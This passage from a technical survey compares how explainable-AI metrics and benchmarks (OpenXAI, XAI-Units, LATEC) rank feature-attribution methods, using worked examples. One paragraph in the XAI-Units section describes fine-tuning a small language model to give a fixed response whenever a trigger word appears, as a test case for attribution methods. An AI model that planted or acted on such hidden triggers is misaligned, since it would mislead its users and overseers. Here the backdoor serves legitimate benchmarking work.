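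The attribench library scales attributions by their largest absolute value before comparing them, so an explanation that doubled everywhere would count as unchanged, whereas Captum would report a change of 100 per cent. One sentence in BEExAI's code description refers to both adding "significant noise" and "a small perturbation".

Captum's developers prefer maximum sensitivity to the Lipschitz estimate because an explanation can jump, which makes the Lipschitz ratio unbounded. For example, if a function is flat up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 1, its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 there. Moving the input from 1.001 to 0.999 gives a Lipschitz ratio of 1 / 0.002 = 500, and moving it from 1.00001 to 0.99999 gives 50,000. Maximum sensitivity without division is 1 in both cases. tint, a library for explaining time-series models, nevertheless offers a Lipschitz estimate, with Captum's default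 radius of 0.02.

### Why SmoothGrad is the most stable method in one paper and among the least stable in another

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on three datasets. SmoothGrad gave the most stable explanations on RRS and ROS, and beat the other methods by 12.7 per cent on average. All seven of the researchers also worked on OpenXAI, where SmoothGrad did badly under the same three metric names. These are the published scores for logistic regression on OpenXAI's synthetic data, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better:

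| Method | RIS | ROS |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.17 | −0.70 |
| Plain gradient | 2.49 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.69 | 11.25 |
| SHAP | 9.35 | 11.69 |
| LIME | 9.10 | 12.17 |
| Random control | 11.58 | 12.34 |

The papers differ in their models and in some settings of the explanation methods, so no single cause is certain. The noise is a strong candidate, because Agarwal and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.05, 5,000 times OpenXAI's.

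If the logarithms are natural, which fits the random control's score, SmoothGrad's 9.69 corresponds to a ratio of about 16,000. The inputs changed by roughly 0.002 per cent, so the explanations must have changed by about 30 per cent. A logistic regression is smooth, and its plain gradient changed by only about 0.02 per cent. SmoothGrad's much larger change almost certainly comes from the random noise it adds to the input before averaging gradients. This noise seems to differ between the original input and the perturbed copy, even though OpenXAI gives every method a fixed seed. LIME and SHAP also rely on random samples here and score about as badly.

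Such a jump is the same size however small the test noise is, so dividing it by the change in the input can give any score, depending on the noise level. With 5,000 times as much noise, SmoothGrad's ratio would fall from 16,000 to about 3, plus any contribution from the larger change in the input. The plain gradient's ratio of 12 would stay about the same. OpenXAI's setting therefore mostly measures whether a method gives the same explanation when run twice. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

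On one heart-disease dataset, SmoothGrad's ROS for the neural network was 26.77, against 15.21 for the random control, making SmoothGrad about 100,000 times less stable than random numbers. This may be because the metric divides by a tiny explanation. Where the network's output is flat, SmoothGrad can return almost zero for one input and something larger for its noisy copy, whereas a list of random numbers is never close to zero.

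The formulas may differ as well. Agarwal and colleagues write the change in the explanation as (e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x), which a programmer would normally compute entry by entry. *OpenXAI* divides by the norm of e(x). If an explanation goes from (10, 0.01) to (10, 0.02), the change is 1 with entry-by-entry division and 0.001 with division by the norm. Entry-by-entry division also fails for any feature whose value in e(x) is 0. One step of a proof in the 2022 paper holds only for division by the norm, so the researchers may have meant that, but a reader who implemented the printed formula entry by entry would get a different metric.

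"Stability" has other meanings too. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a definition that considers only changes to unimportant features, so an explanation may change freely when an important feature changes. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is a set of selected features, and it is stable if adding a few more features rarely changes the model's prediction. The paper shows LIME and SHAP explanations of one image that overlap heavily but have very different stability rates.

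### Randomising the model

Stability scores cannot catch a method that returns the same heatmap for every input. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, proposed a test that can. It changes the model and checks that the explanation changes too:

1. Explain a prediction of the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and explain the prediction again.
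3. Measure how similar the new explanation is to the original.
4. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until every layer is random.

If a method's explanations stay similar after the network's weights are randomised, the method does not depend on what the network learned. An edge detector fails this test. For the model f = 2a + b, the gradient is the list of weights, so it changes when they do.

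The procedure leaves several choices open, and the small model shows how they matter:

- **Absolute values.** If the random weights are −2 and −1, the gradient goes from (2, 1) to (−2, −1), a complete reversal. A program that takes absolute values sees no change and fails the method.
- **Normalisation.** If the random weights are 20 and 10, the gradient is ten times as large. After division by the largest value, it is identical to the original.
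- **Similarity measure.** Quantus offers several, including the mean absolute difference and Kendall's τ. For the change from (2, 1) to (20, 10), the mean absolute difference is 13.5, a large change. Kendall's τ is 1, which means no change, because the order of the features is the same.
- **Layer order.** A program can randomise layers cumulatively from the output down, cumulatively from the input up, or one at a time.

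Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, report that the original model-randomisation tests used absolute attribution values. When Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test with signed values, Integrated Gradients passed instead of failing. Binder and colleagues also cite two studies in which a method's result depended on the task or the model.

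### Noise and unchanged layers

Binder and colleagues started from a contradiction between two tests, which they ran on three networks with the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images. In the randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did worse than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The faithfulness test replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies and recorded the output. There, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat all three, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards from layer to layer.

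They found two reasons why a good explanation can score badly in the randomisation test. The first is that the test rewards noise. The usual similarity measure, SSIM, compares small patches of two heatmaps and contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated random patches have a covariance of about zero. With variances of 0.04 and the usual constant of 0.0009, the factor is 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.01, and the method passes almost perfectly. Two patches with a correlation of 0.5 get 0.51. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient methods get some of this advantage too. Binder and colleagues prove that, when the covariance isn't negative, no heatmap with the same patch averages can beat an uncorrelated one on this measure.

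The second is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper layers do. A faithful explanation gives the patch no importance before or after randomisation, so the two heatmaps stay partly alike. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. By the paper's formula, if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most a 3 per cent chance of contributing more. If the weaker group is 100 times as large, the chance can reach 25 per cent.

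Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the scores of its 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. The explanation hardly changed, which was appropriate because the scores were largely preserved.

The noise argument rules out ranking methods by this test, because anyone can improve a method's score by adding random numbers to its output. The contradiction with the faithfulness test is weaker evidence, because removal tests rank methods differently under different settings, and Binder and colleagues concede that theirs is imperfect. Several of them also helped invent LRP, one of the methods the randomisation test penalises.

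Binder and colleagues accept that the original test still has a narrower use, which is to show whether an explanation changes when the weights change, as it should. Their argument about unchanged layers is also much weaker once every layer has been randomised. A method that gives the same heatmap for a trained network and a completely random one is not explaining what the network learned.

### The smooth and efficient versions in Quantus

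Quantus' developers have since added two versions of the test in response to these objections. The smooth version averages the explanations of several noisy copies of the input before comparing the trained and randomised networks. This cancels much of the noise in gradient methods, so the noise improves their scores less. A random control passes even with averaging, because averages of unrelated random heatmaps are still unrelated. Users also have to choose the number of copies and the strength of the noise.

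The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and compares the entropy of the explanations before and after, rather than their similarity. Entropy measures complexity, which should rise because a random network is unlikely to concentrate on a few features. This removes the choice of layer order. A random control no longer passes, since it is equally complex both times. The test is also faster because it needs one randomised network instead of one for each layer.

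However, the result depends on how the program computes entropy. For the model f = a + b, the correct gradient is (1, 1), and random weights might change it to (2, 0.5). If the program measures how evenly the total is spread over the features, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.50, and the correct explanation fails. If it sorts the values into bins and measures how varied they are, entropy rises from 0 to 0.69, and the same explanation passes.

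## Benchmarks that supply the correct explanation

The metrics described so far are proxies, because nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network. Some benchmarks use data or models so simple that their developers can write down a ground-truth explanation in advance. The score measures how closely an explanation matches the ground truth, so it doesn't depend on a replacement value. But developers still have to decide what makes an explanation correct, and OpenXAI and XAI-Units use different definitions.

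### A rule that generates the data

OpenXAI includes a generator of synthetic data. With the published settings, it produces points with 20 features in ten clusters, and each cluster has its own labelling rule:

1. The program draws a weight between −1 and 1 for every feature.
2. It keeps each weight with a probability of 0.25 and sets the rest to zero, so about five features matter in a typical cluster.
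3. For each point, it adds up the features times their weights and converts the sum to a probability.
4. It labels the point positive if this probability is above the median, so that the two classes have the same size.

The developers wanted each neighbourhood to be separate and have a clear set of influential features. The weights that remain in a cluster are the intended ground-truth explanation for its points.

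These weights describe the data, while an attribution describes a model trained on the data. The developers connect the two with a theorem. If the features are independent, the clusters are far apart and each cluster has one clear rule, then the most accurate model will rely on the same features as the rule, in the same order. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model relied on other features, a model that relied on the right ones would be more accurate.

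The second model doesn't have to be more accurate, because accuracy depends only on the labels. Suppose the rule in one cluster is that a point is positive if 2a + b is above zero. A model that outputs 2a + b and one that outputs (2a + b)(1 + b²) both label every point correctly, since 1 + b² is always positive. At a = b = 1, their gradients are (2, 1) and (4, 8), so they rank the features in opposite orders.

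The trained models are also not perfectly accurate. On the synthetic data, OpenXAI's logistic regression classifies 81.76 per cent of test cases correctly and its neural network 90.32 per cent. Lee and colleagues likewise object that an imperfect model is not guaranteed to match the generator's weights. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argued in 2021 that comparing explanations with a known rule can be wrong for networks that process graphs.

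The objection also applies to XAI-Bench, which derives its ground truth from the distribution of its synthetic data. If a model uses only one of two identical columns, a data-based definition could split the credit between them, while a model-based definition would assign it all to the column the model uses.

### What OpenXAI's results compare against

The main text of the OpenXAI paper says that the ground-truth explanations come from the data generator, but the appendix says that they are the coefficients of the logistic regression models. The results fit the appendix. Plain gradients get a perfect score on the synthetic data, which has ten clusters with ten different rules. A logistic regression has one list of coefficients for all inputs, so its gradient ranks the features identically everywhere and could not match all ten rules. The published tables also give no agreement scores for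 the neural networks, even on the synthetic data, where the generator's weights would be available. The evaluation code shown in the paper takes the inputs, labels, model and explanations, with no argument for a ground truth from the data.

Using coefficients avoids the problem with the theorem, because they do describe the model. It also lets the developers score explanations on real datasets, but only for logistic regression, and it assumes the correct explanation is a sensitivity-type attribution.

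For example, the model f = 2a + b has coefficients (2, 1). At a = 1, b = 5, its contributions measured from an average input of (0, 0) are (2, 5). OpenXAI has six metrics that compare an explanation with the coefficients. The first four use the k top-ranked features and average over every possible k, and the last two use the whole ranking. The table gives the scores for both the coefficients and the contributions.

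| Metric | What it measures | Gradient (2, 1) | Contributions (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 1 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 1 | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common, with the same position and sign | 1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | 1 | −1 |
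| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 1 | 0 |

If the developers had chosen the contributions as the correct explanation, the two columns would swap. Both attributions describe the model accurately, yet each gets the worst possible rank correlation when the other is used as the correct answer.

### Why some methods cannot lose

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by its coefficient, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. By the chain rule, its gradient at any input is the vector of coefficients times the slope of the curve at that point. The slope is always positive, so the gradient's entries have the same signs and ranking as the coefficients. SmoothGrad averages these gradients over noisy inputs, so its result is also a positive multiple of the coefficients.

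OpenXAI runs Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the distance from the reference input, so the method also returns a multiple of the coefficients. To keep LIME's samples local, the developers draw them from a narrow region around the input and don't sort continuous values into bins, so LIME's fitted weights are also close to the coefficients.

The remaining methods, SHAP and gradient times input, return contributions. In the current edition of the paper, the first three methods score 1.000 or close to it on every agreement metric for both HELOC, a dataset of home-equity loan applications, and Adult Income. SHAP's rank correlation is 0.291 on HELOC and 0.319 on Adult Income. These numbers measure how often a feature with a large coefficient also makes a large contribution, and they give little evidence about whether SHAP computed the contributions correctly.

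The pattern holds for the other datasets. In the table, "gradients" stands for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which have identical scores. The last three columns give the prediction gap on important features (PGI), where higher is better.

| Dataset | Rank correlation: gradients | LIME | SHAP | PGI: gradients | SHAP | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.868 | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
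| COMPAS | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.287 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Framingham | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.208 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| German Credit | 1.000 | 0.995 | −0.001 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| Pima Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.986 | −0.047 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.000 | 0.920 | −0.053 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

On German Credit, SHAP's attributions match the coefficients no better than random numbers would. Many of the table's columns are probably yes/no indicators set to 0. If SHAP uses zero as its baseline, it gives such a column an attribution of zero, however large the coefficient is.

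### Prediction gaps reward the same order

PGI measures how much a model's prediction changes when noise is added to the top-ranked features, and its companion PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) does the same for the remaining features. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. Neither metric uses a ground-truth explanation, so they could in principle provide independent evidence.

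For a logistic regression and small noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, PGI is approximately

PGI ≈ s · 0.1 · √(2/π) · √(Σ wᵢ² over the top k features)

where s is the slope of the curve at the input and wᵢ are the coefficients. For every k, the score is highest when the top k features are those with the largest coefficients, regardless of sign. The present value of a feature appears only in s, which is the same for all explanations.

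Without the curve, the model is f = 2a + b. At (1, 5), noise on a changes the output by 0.16 on average, and noise on b changes it by 0.08. With k = 1, ranking the features by gradient puts a first, which gives a PGI of 0.16 and a PGU of 0.08. Ranking them by contribution puts b first and swaps the two scores. If the metric instead set the top feature to zero, the output would fall by 2 under the gradient ranking and by 5 under the contribution ranking.

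In OpenXAI's tests on logistic regression, all eight faithfulness metrics favour the order of the coefficients, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. The results mostly fit this pattern, with SHAP scoring worse than the gradients on five of the six datasets in the table. On German Credit the two tie on PGI, but SHAP scores worse on PGU (0.040 against 0.035 for the gradients).

Neural networks have no fixed coefficients, but small noise still favours sensitivities. On Adult Income, plain gradients get a PGI of 0.230 for the neural network, while SHAP gets 0.068, about the same as the random control's 0.069. It is safer to read this as evidence that contributions are a poor guide to the effect of small changes to this network than as evidence that SHAP explains the network no better than chance. The network for German Credit is an exception, with SHAP at 0.063 and plain gradients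 at 0.056. This may be partly because the metric flips yes/no columns completely instead of changing them slightly.

The developers compute the score for every k to avoid picking one. They started with tables because lending, medicine and criminal justice mostly use tabular data, and because even on small tables researchers did not yet know which methods work well. These reasons don't show whether sensitivities or contributions are the better standard.

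### Different results in two editions

The 2022 first edition of the OpenXAI paper used the same definition of a correct explanation as the current edition but reported different results. LIME beat the other methods on sign agreement by 61.6 per cent on average, and SmoothGrad was the most faithful on PGU. In the current edition's tables for logistic regression, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients have perfect sign agreement and tie on PGU.

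In the old scores, plain gradients had a perfect rank correlation on HELOC but a feature agreement of only 0.957. HELOC has 23 columns, and 22/23 is 0.957. On Adult Income, which has 13 columns, the feature agreement was 0.923, or 12/13. For HELOC, the program apparently took the area under a curve from k = 1 to k = 23, which is 22 units wide, and divided it by 23, so no explanation could score 1.

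Sign agreement was much lower, at 0.469 on HELOC and 0.138 on Adult Income for plain gradients. A possible cause is that the program explained whichever class the model predicted but always compared the result with the coefficients for the positive class. Every sign in the gradient would then be reversed when the model predicts the negative class, so the score would measure how often the model predicts the positive class, not the quality of the gradients. The model would predict the positive class about 49 per cent of the time on HELOC and 15 per cent on Adult Income, and both rates are plausible.

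The PGI scores from 2022 are odd as well. On Adult Income, the random control scored 0.326 and plain gradients only 0.297, although the gradients ranked the features exactly as the coefficients do. SmoothGrad scored 0.485. These numbers would make sense if the program ranked features by signed values, which puts a feature with a large negative gradient last, and its version of SmoothGrad returned absolute values. SmoothGrad's lead would then come from how the program handled signs.

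These causes are inferences from the published tables, and the developers may have made other changes between editions. In any case, the kinds of implementation choice that affect infidelity and deletion also affected this benchmark, even though it supplies a ground-truth explanation.

### An argument for contributions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that three common requirements determine the attribution of a linear model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, state them as follows:

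- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the output at the reference input.
- **Sensitivity:** a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions.

For f = 2a + b, linearity allows 2a and b to be explained separately. In 2a, b has no effect and gets zero, so by completeness a gets the whole change, 2(a − a′), where a′ is its reference value. Likewise, b gets b − b′. At (1, 5) with a reference of (0, 0), the attributions are (2, 5). The coefficients (2, 1) fail completeness because they add up to 3, while f changes by 7.

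This is a good argument for contributions if the user wants numbers that add up to the prediction, but a user who wants to know how to change the prediction has no reason to demand completeness.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider these requirements too restrictive and keep only linearity. They build attributions from very simple models. In one version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature is held fixed and the others range over all their values. For f = 2a + b with both features between 0 and 1, the attribution at (0.6, 0.9) is (1.7, 1.9), which ranks b first. The coefficients (2, 1) and the contributions from zero (1.2, 0.9) both rank a first. Even a linear model with two features can therefore have three defensible attributions, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau note that there is no consensus on what a correct explanation is.

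### Models built by hand

The networks in XAI-Units have hand-set weights, so they cannot deviate from the intended rule through training. The developers usually define the correct attribution as a feature's contribution, measured by the change in output when the feature is set to zero. On a model that returns a weighted sum, KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had a mean squared error of 0.000. The same would be true for f = 2a + b at (1, 5), where SHAP's attribution of (2, 5) is exactly right and the gradient, (2, 1), has a mean squared error of 8.

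Integrated Gradients and a version of LIME also had zero error on the weighted sum, although they score nearly perfectly under OpenXAI's opposite definition too. XAI-Units uses Captum's implementations with their usual settings, which return contributions. Each benchmark's implementation of the method returns the type of attribution that the benchmark rewards.

Where features interact, one more choice affects the results. Lee and colleagues remove such features one after another, and the order of removal differs between two datasets. In the first, an on/off feature cancels a number. In the second, an on/off feature changes the weight of a number. The table below works through a small example of each:

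- **Cancellation:** the number is 3 and the switch is on, which cancels it, so the output is 0. With the switch off, the output would be 3.
- **Interaction:** the number is 3 and the switch is on, which doubles its weight from 1 to 2, so the output is 6.

Each pair lists the number's attribution first and the switch's second.

| Example | Remove the switch first | Remove the number first | Shapley values |
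|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | (3, −3) | (0, 0) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Interaction | (3, 3) | (6, 0) | (4.5, 1.5) |

XAI-Units removes the switch first for cancellation and the number first for interaction, so the correct answers are (3, −3) and (6, 0). Gradient methods return (0, 0) for cancelled features, because the hand-built network's gradient is zero there, and they match the (6, 0) rule for interactions. They should therefore do badly on the first dataset and perfectly on the second. The published errors show this pattern:

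| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |

The gradient methods would be exactly right in both small examples if the benchmark always removed the number first, while Shapley values would be closer in both if it always removed the switch first. Each order makes sense for the example that uses it. A doctor whose patient has a normal temperature because of a drug probably wants to see both the reassuring reading and the drug that cancels the reassurance. But the appendix gives no reason for changing the order, and the order determines which family of methods scores better.

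Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's poor results to its fitting a linear model to a non-linear one. This can't be the whole explanation, because KernelSHAP's regression recovers the exact Shapley values, even for non-linear models, if it covers every combination of features. Shapley value sampling estimates the same values with much smaller errors, so the more likely cause is that KernelSHAP ran with too few samples.

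Another dataset contains features whose zero value carries information, such as a heart rate of 0. The paper says that a good method should give such a feature a non-zero attribution. But its printed formula measures the change when the feature goes to zero, which is always zero for a feature that is already zero. A method that gave the feature a non-zero attribution would therefore lose points.

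For a model that returns 1 if all its inputs are true and −1 otherwise, XAI-Units uses a different definition of the correct explanation from the one it uses for the weighted sum. With ten true inputs, making any one of them false lowers the output by 2. Single removal would give every feature 2, but XAI-Units gives each feature 0.2, which is a sensible way to make the scores add up to 2.

### Trained models in XAI-Units

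On the cancellation data, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 for the hand-built network to 0.060 for its trained version, even though the trained network followed the rule less exactly. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so that fewer gradients are exactly zero. A method's score on a hand-built network can therefore depend on the network's wiring as well as the rule it follows. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on such networks may not carry over to real ones.

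For images, the developers place a shape on a textured background and measure the share of the attribution that falls on the shape. When they trained a convolutional network on images in which backgrounds and shapes were unrelated, Integrated Gradients put 95 per cent of its attribution on the shape. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, the share fell to 53 per cent. The network had probably learned to use the background, so the explanation may be faithful despite its lower score. For a vision transformer, a network that can relate any part of an image to any other, the share was 68 per cent even with unrelated backgrounds. The transformer could be relying on the background, or the method could be explaining it badly, and the score isn't enough to determine which.

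For text, the benchmark uses a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fine-tuned to give a fixed response whenever an unusual trigger word appears in the prompt. The correct explanation should point to that word. An explanation method that removes one word at a time and measures the effect scored a perfect 1.000 on a version trained to react very reliably, but 0.078 on a milder version. Training the model to react so reliably reduced its general ability. It solved only 8.0 per cent of the problems on a school mathematics test, compared with about 50 per cent for the original model.

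## From single scores to rankings of explanation methods

A metric returns one score for each explained input, but a user choosing an explanation method needs a ranking of methods. To produce one, a program summarises the scores over inputs, datasets, models and sometimes metrics, and at some point converts them to ranks. Programs that do these steps differently can rank different methods first, even when their scores are identical.

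### Mean, median, logarithm and rank

The table below contains invented infidelity scores for three explanation methods on five images. Lower is better.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Image 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Image 4 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Image 5 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Mean | 14 | **8.8** | 23.6 |
| Median | **4** | 7 | 6 |
| Average of the logarithms, converted back | 6.3 | 6.7 | **5.7** |
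| Average rank | 2.0 | 2.4 | **1.6** |

B ranks first by the mean, A by the median, and C by the other two summaries. The mean and the average rank give opposite orders.

Without image 5, C would have the lowest mean, at 4.5 against 5 for A and 6 for B. In practice, one image can skew mean infidelity and relative stability scores in the same way because these scores have no upper limit, whereas a faithfulness correlation stays between −1 and 1.

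The median ignores outliers, so C's score on image 5 could rise from 100 to a million without changing C's median. This helps if the large score comes from one odd image, but it is a drawback for a user who needs to know that a method sometimes fails badly.

Averaging logarithms compares scores by their ratio, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 50 to 100. But a perfect infidelity of 0 has no logarithm, so a program has to add a small constant first. With five images, a single 0 in place of a 1 divides the resulting geometric mean by about 4 if the constant is 0.001, and by about 63 if it is 10⁻⁹. A results table on a logarithmic scale may instead report the logarithm of the mean, which ranks methods as the mean does. In the invented data, that would put B first, not C.

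The average rank is the mean of a method's ranks across all images. It gives every image the same weight but doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between methods. C's narrow lead over A on image 4 (10 against 12) counts as two ranks because B lies between them, while A's much wider lead over C on image 5 (50 against 100) counts as only one. C would also win by BEExAI's count of first places, which discards even more information.

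A program that averages scores before ranking the methods can put a different method first than one that ranks the methods and then averages the ranks. The same choice arises when a program combines results across datasets and models.

### Combining metrics with different units

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation have different scales, and a better explanation method has lower infidelity but higher faithfulness correlation. A common solution is to rescale each metric's scores so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and then average each method's rescaled scores.

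In another invented example, methods P, Q and R have faithfulness correlations of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 and infidelities of 8, 2 and 10. After rescaling, P averages 0.63 and Q averages 0.75, so Q ranks first. If R's infidelity were 5,000 instead of 10, the infidelities of P and Q would both rescale to almost exactly 1, and P would rank first with an average of 1.00 to Q's 0.75. R is last on both metrics in either case, yet its infidelity determines which of the other two ranks first.

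Ranks avoid this problem. P and Q each come first on one metric and second on the other, so they tie whatever R's infidelity is.

### LATEC, a benchmark with 20 metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. The benchmark covers images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which describe an object by a set of points in space. It uses three datasets and three model architectures for each type of data.

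This gives 7,560 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method and metric. A full grid would have 9,180, but three methods work only on transformers, and the researchers left another three out of the point-cloud tests. Each combination has scores for 50 inputs, which makes 378,000 scores in total.

LATEC's code for the explanation methods builds on Captum and its code for the metrics on Quantus, with changes for three-dimensional data. Klein and colleagues also made every method return only positive values and normalised each explanation. LATEC therefore has one implementation of each metric, and all the metrics score the same explanations, so if the metrics still rank the methods differently, differences between toolkits can't be the reason.

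### How often the metrics agree

Klein and colleagues test agreement for one explanation method and one family of metrics at a time:

1. For one dataset and one model, each metric in the family ranks all the explanation methods.
2. The researchers collect the ranks that the chosen method received and calculate their variance.
3. Levene's test, which compares variances, checks whether this variance is significantly smaller than that of random ranks. The significance level is 10 per cent.
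4. They repeat this for every dataset and model and report the share of cases that pass.

On images, KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients (another name for GradientShap) and DeepLIFT SHAP passed in a large majority of cases. Occlusion, gradient times input, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT passed in only about 27 per cent of cases, averaged over the three families of metrics. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records the change in output. ScoreCAM builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network.

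At a 10 per cent significance level, random ranks would pass about one time in ten, so 27 per cent is better than chance but not by much. The metrics may still agree in some of the other 73 per cent, because each test uses only three to eleven ranks, too few to detect moderate agreement reliably. There are also only nine pairs of dataset and model for images.

In the combined ranking for images, occlusion comes 2nd of 17 methods on faithfulness correlation, 3rd on region perturbation, 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping. Its ranks across all eleven faithfulness metrics have a standard deviation of 5.1, compared with about 4.7 for eleven random ranks between 1 and 17. Whether an evaluation recommends occlusion can therefore depend on which of these metrics it uses.

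The disagreement occurred across datasets and architectures. On point clouds, the faithfulness ranks had an average standard deviation of 2.9 for one model and 3.0 for another. Ranking the 11 methods that apply to those models at random would give about 3.0.

Klein and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to similarity between metrics and explanation methods. Occlusion and region perturbation both replace whole regions, so occlusion scores well on region perturbation but poorly on metrics that change a few pixels at a time. Metrics designed to correct a weakness in older ones also rank methods differently from them. ROAD, for example, fills removed pixels with estimates from their neighbours plus some noise, to keep the image closer to the training data. Its rankings correlate negatively with those of the pixel-by-pixel metrics it was meant to improve on.

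### Agreement is not always a good sign

KernelSHAP is one of the methods on which the metrics agree, and most of them rank it low. Its median faithfulness rank on images is 15th of 17. This may be because LATEC divides an image into a grid of about 200 patches but gives KernelSHAP only 10 samples to estimate all their attributions, so the result is probably close to noise. The low ranking shows that the metrics can identify a very poor explanation, but it is weak evidence against KernelSHAP with a reasonable number of samples.

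The three complexity metrics agree almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues distrust them. The metrics treat each pixel separately and ignore whether important pixels are next to each other. They therefore assign higher complexity to coarse heatmaps that highlight one region than to maps of scattered pixels, although the researchers find the coarse maps more localised and less noisy.

Metrics that work in similar ways can also dominate a combined ranking. Three of the six robustness metrics are the relative stability scores (RIS, ROS and RRS), which rank the 17 methods almost identically on images. If their ranks are averaged and counted as one metric, Integrated Gradients rises from ninth to third for robustness. Raw attention, which displays a transformer's attention weights, falls from joint third to tenth. Expected Gradients ranks first with either method of counting.

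### LATEC's way of combining the scores

Klein and colleagues criticise the common practice of averaging normalised scores over a few metrics. Their own scheme takes the median first and never averages scores from different metrics:

1. Normalise the scores for each metric and dataset.
2. Take the median over the 50 inputs for each combination of dataset and model.
3. Average these medians over the datasets and models of one data type.
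4. Rank the explanation methods separately for each metric.
5. Report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks within each family of metrics.

This would put A first in the invented table, because A has the lowest median. The standard deviation in the last step is the most useful addition, because it distinguishes a method that comes 8th on every metric from one that alternates between 1st and 15th. Both have the same average rank, but a user should treat them very differently.

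LATEC labels disagreement as high or low by comparing the methods with each other, so a method can have "low" disagreement merely because the others have more. LATEC also has no random control, since the researchers wanted to compare methods, not establish whether any of them is faithful. The top-ranked method could in principle be barely better than random numbers, which is a real concern because Stassin and colleagues found that some faithfulness metrics rank a random control well.

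Metric settings need similar caution. The researchers started from recommended values and adjusted them when the scores bunched together or barely distinguished between the methods. They finished tuning before looking at rankings, so they could not favour a particular method. But the tuning does favour settings that make methods look different, whether or not the explanations differ in quality. The adjustments could be large. For example, the noise in the local Lipschitz estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 for ImageNet and 0.0002 for a set of retinal scans.

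Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice, saying that it consistently ranks near the top for faithfulness and robustness. This holds for images, but on point clouds its average faithfulness rank is 8.0 among 14 methods, slightly worse than the 7.5 expected by chance. On images, it also ranks last of 17 methods on all three complexity metrics, although this matters less if those metrics are as flawed as the researchers think. Rankings transferred well between datasets and models of the same data type but poorly between data types.

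### Choosing settings to make a method win

LATEC uses many metrics with one setting each. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, instead take one metric and vary its settings. They show how a researcher could manipulate an evaluation by choosing these settings while staying within accepted practice.

The metric is pixel flipping, summarised by the area under the curve, so lower is better. They first collected settings that are common in published work:

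- three values for the number of pixels removed per step;
- three ways to replace them: Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur;
- attributions with or without normalisation.

This gives 18 settings, any of which a researcher could defend by citing earlier papers. One search of these settings finds the setting that gives a particular explanation method its best score. A second search looks for the setting that most favours one method over its rivals.

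They tested LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), PneumoniaMNIST (small chest X-rays) and ImageNet. The number of images ranged from 100 for ImageNet to 1,000 for MNIST and FashionMNIST.

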